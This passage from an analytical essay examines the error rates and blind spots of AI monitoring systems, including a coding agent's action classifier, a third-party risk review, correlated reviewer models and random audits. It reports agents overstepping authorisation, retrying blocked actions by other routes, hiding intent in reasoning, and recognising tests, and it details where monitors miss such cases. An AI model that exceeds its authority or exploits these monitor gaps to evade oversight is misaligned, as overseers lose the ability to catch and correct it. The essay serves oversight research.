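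A model reviewer can read far larger samples than people can. A 5% sample of 600,000 cleared trajectories contains the 30,000 needed to show that at most one in 10,000 is harmful, and people need to read only the trajectories the reviewer flags. But the one-in-10,000 limit applies only to harm the reviewer can recognise. If neither the probes nor the reviewer can detect a kind of harm, the sample will look clean however common that harm is.

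The news accounts describe random sampling only after the probes. A company could also randomly audit some of what each later stage discards. At the example company, a trajectory that the monitor flags and the second stage discards has a one in 16,000 chance of being harmful, compared with one in 65,000 for a trajectory the monitor never flagged. Random audits should therefore sample the second stage's discards more heavily than the trajectories the monitor never flagged.

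### Two stages and a stopping rule in Claude Code

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code applies two stages to single actions. The first stage answers only yes or no, with an instruction to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the same input again and reasons before it decides. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company made the system the default on several of its subscription plans in August 2026. Anthropic measured its error rates per action on three sets of data:

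| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes 95% of the false positives and loses about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. This is a much better trade than in the worked example, even though both stages use the same evidence. A stricter first stage alone would probably have done worse. If its scores followed bell curves, limiting it to a 0.4% false positive rate would have cut its catch rate from 93% to about 59%, while the two stages together caught 83%. But with only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be from about 8% to 30%.

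In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but every attempt did more harm than good.

Unclear requests make the problem worse. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones in the stress test with ambiguous requests mentioned earlier. BestHub notes that the test deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, so its miss rate of 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

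Run length also has an effect in practice. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's team found at least one block in roughly 10% of its session transcripts. Some of those blocks were presumably correct, but if all of them were wrong and independent, a false positive rate of 0.4% per checked action would produce this result in sessions of 26 checked actions. The sessions could be much longer than that, because the classifier doesn't check file reads or edits inside the project folder.

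When an agent reaches auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system ends the run if nobody is there to ask. If wrong blocks were independent, a harmless run of 2,000 checked actions would have about a one in 7,800 chance of three in a row and a one in 4,000 chance of 20 in total. But a blocked agent looks for another way to do the same thing, and the classifier may block that too. If each wrong block had a 50% chance of being followed by another, the three-in-a-row rule would stop about 86% of harmless runs of this length.

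The chance of at least one miss also grows with the number of attempts. If an agent makes three overeager attempts and each has an independent 17% chance of getting through, there is a 43% chance that at least one does.

Even so, the classifier does much better than people who approve each action as they work. Hyrax describes a test in which people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 937. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers were answering quick prompts, so their results don't predict how well an auditor would do with an hour per trajectory.

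### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

One classifier's error rates can't show whether a company's monitoring as a whole would catch a dangerous agent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a broader argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report rates catastrophic harm from known misalignment as likely to be mitigated, but rates mitigation of such harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment as only somewhat likely.

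Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument on METR's behalf. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

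The review is an expert judgement and doesn't measure error rates. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but METR says that the company redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

If the risk is low because agents can't yet cause a catastrophe, a record without catastrophes is poor evidence of good monitoring, since a weak monitor would leave the same record as a strong one. The base rate of severe harm could rise with the next model while the monitor's true-positive rate was still unknown.

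### Reviewers that share the agent's blind spots

Backslash Security asks whether one AI model can guard another. In auto mode, a Claude model checks the actions of Claude agents. If an agent fails to detect that an action exceeds its authority, a reviewer with similar training may miss it too. More reviewers of the same kind would then add cost without catching more harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for security incidents in which a Claude model also reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts. The model found all four known incidents. That is encouraging, but a reviewer that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. All four also came from the same partner's tests.

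Reviewers can also fail together because they rely on the same evidence. At OpenAI, the layer 1 reviewer reads the agent's written reasoning, and the layer 2 investigator can read it too. But OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising a model for bad intentions in its reasoning didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and taught the model to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore doesn't change a model's training reward when a monitor flags the model.

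If the agent's reasoning is misleading, it could mislead both layers. The network logs in layer 3 provide separate evidence because they record connections regardless of what the agent wrote. For a similar reason, Anthropic removes the agent's messages, along with its tool results, from the input to auto mode's classifier. Including both made the classifier perform worse on overeager actions.

A company can measure how often two reviewer models miss the same harmful runs by giving both the same staged cases. Suppose one model misses 20 of 200 harmful runs and the other misses 30. If their misses were unrelated, about three runs would be missed by both. If both miss the same 15, adding the second model to the first catches only five more runs.

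Real cases allow a rougher estimate. Suppose one model finds 40 harmful runs, another finds 30, and 24 of these are the same runs. The second model found 60% of the first one's cases. If it finds 60% of all harmful runs, the 30 it found are 60% of a total of 50. The two models found 46 between them, so about four are missing. But if there were another 20 harmful runs that neither model could recognise, the counts would be the same and the estimate would miss those runs.

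Comparing models therefore can't reveal blind spots they all share, and some weaknesses extend across companies. Martin and Roger found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all missed more dangerous actions in very long transcripts. Comparing overall catch rates reveals even less. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors caught significantly more cases when they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol than on two related models, partly because OpenAI had tuned the prompt for Sol. The difference in catch rates doesn't show whether the related models missed the same cases as Sol.

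Random human audits can find some of the harm that all the models miss, at least when that harm is common. Suppose one trajectory in 200 contains overreach and two different models both clear a fifth of those cases. Auditing ten randomly chosen cleared trajectories a day would find one of these missed cases about every three months, if the auditors recognised every case they saw. Random audits are too few to catch rare attacks, so the company has to stage examples instead.

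OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. If a model writes the staged cases, it may leave out the kinds of harm that a similar model can't recognise, so people should write some of them. Agents may also behave differently in a staged run. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has warned that models may be better than its researchers believe at recognising tests and understanding how the company monitors them.
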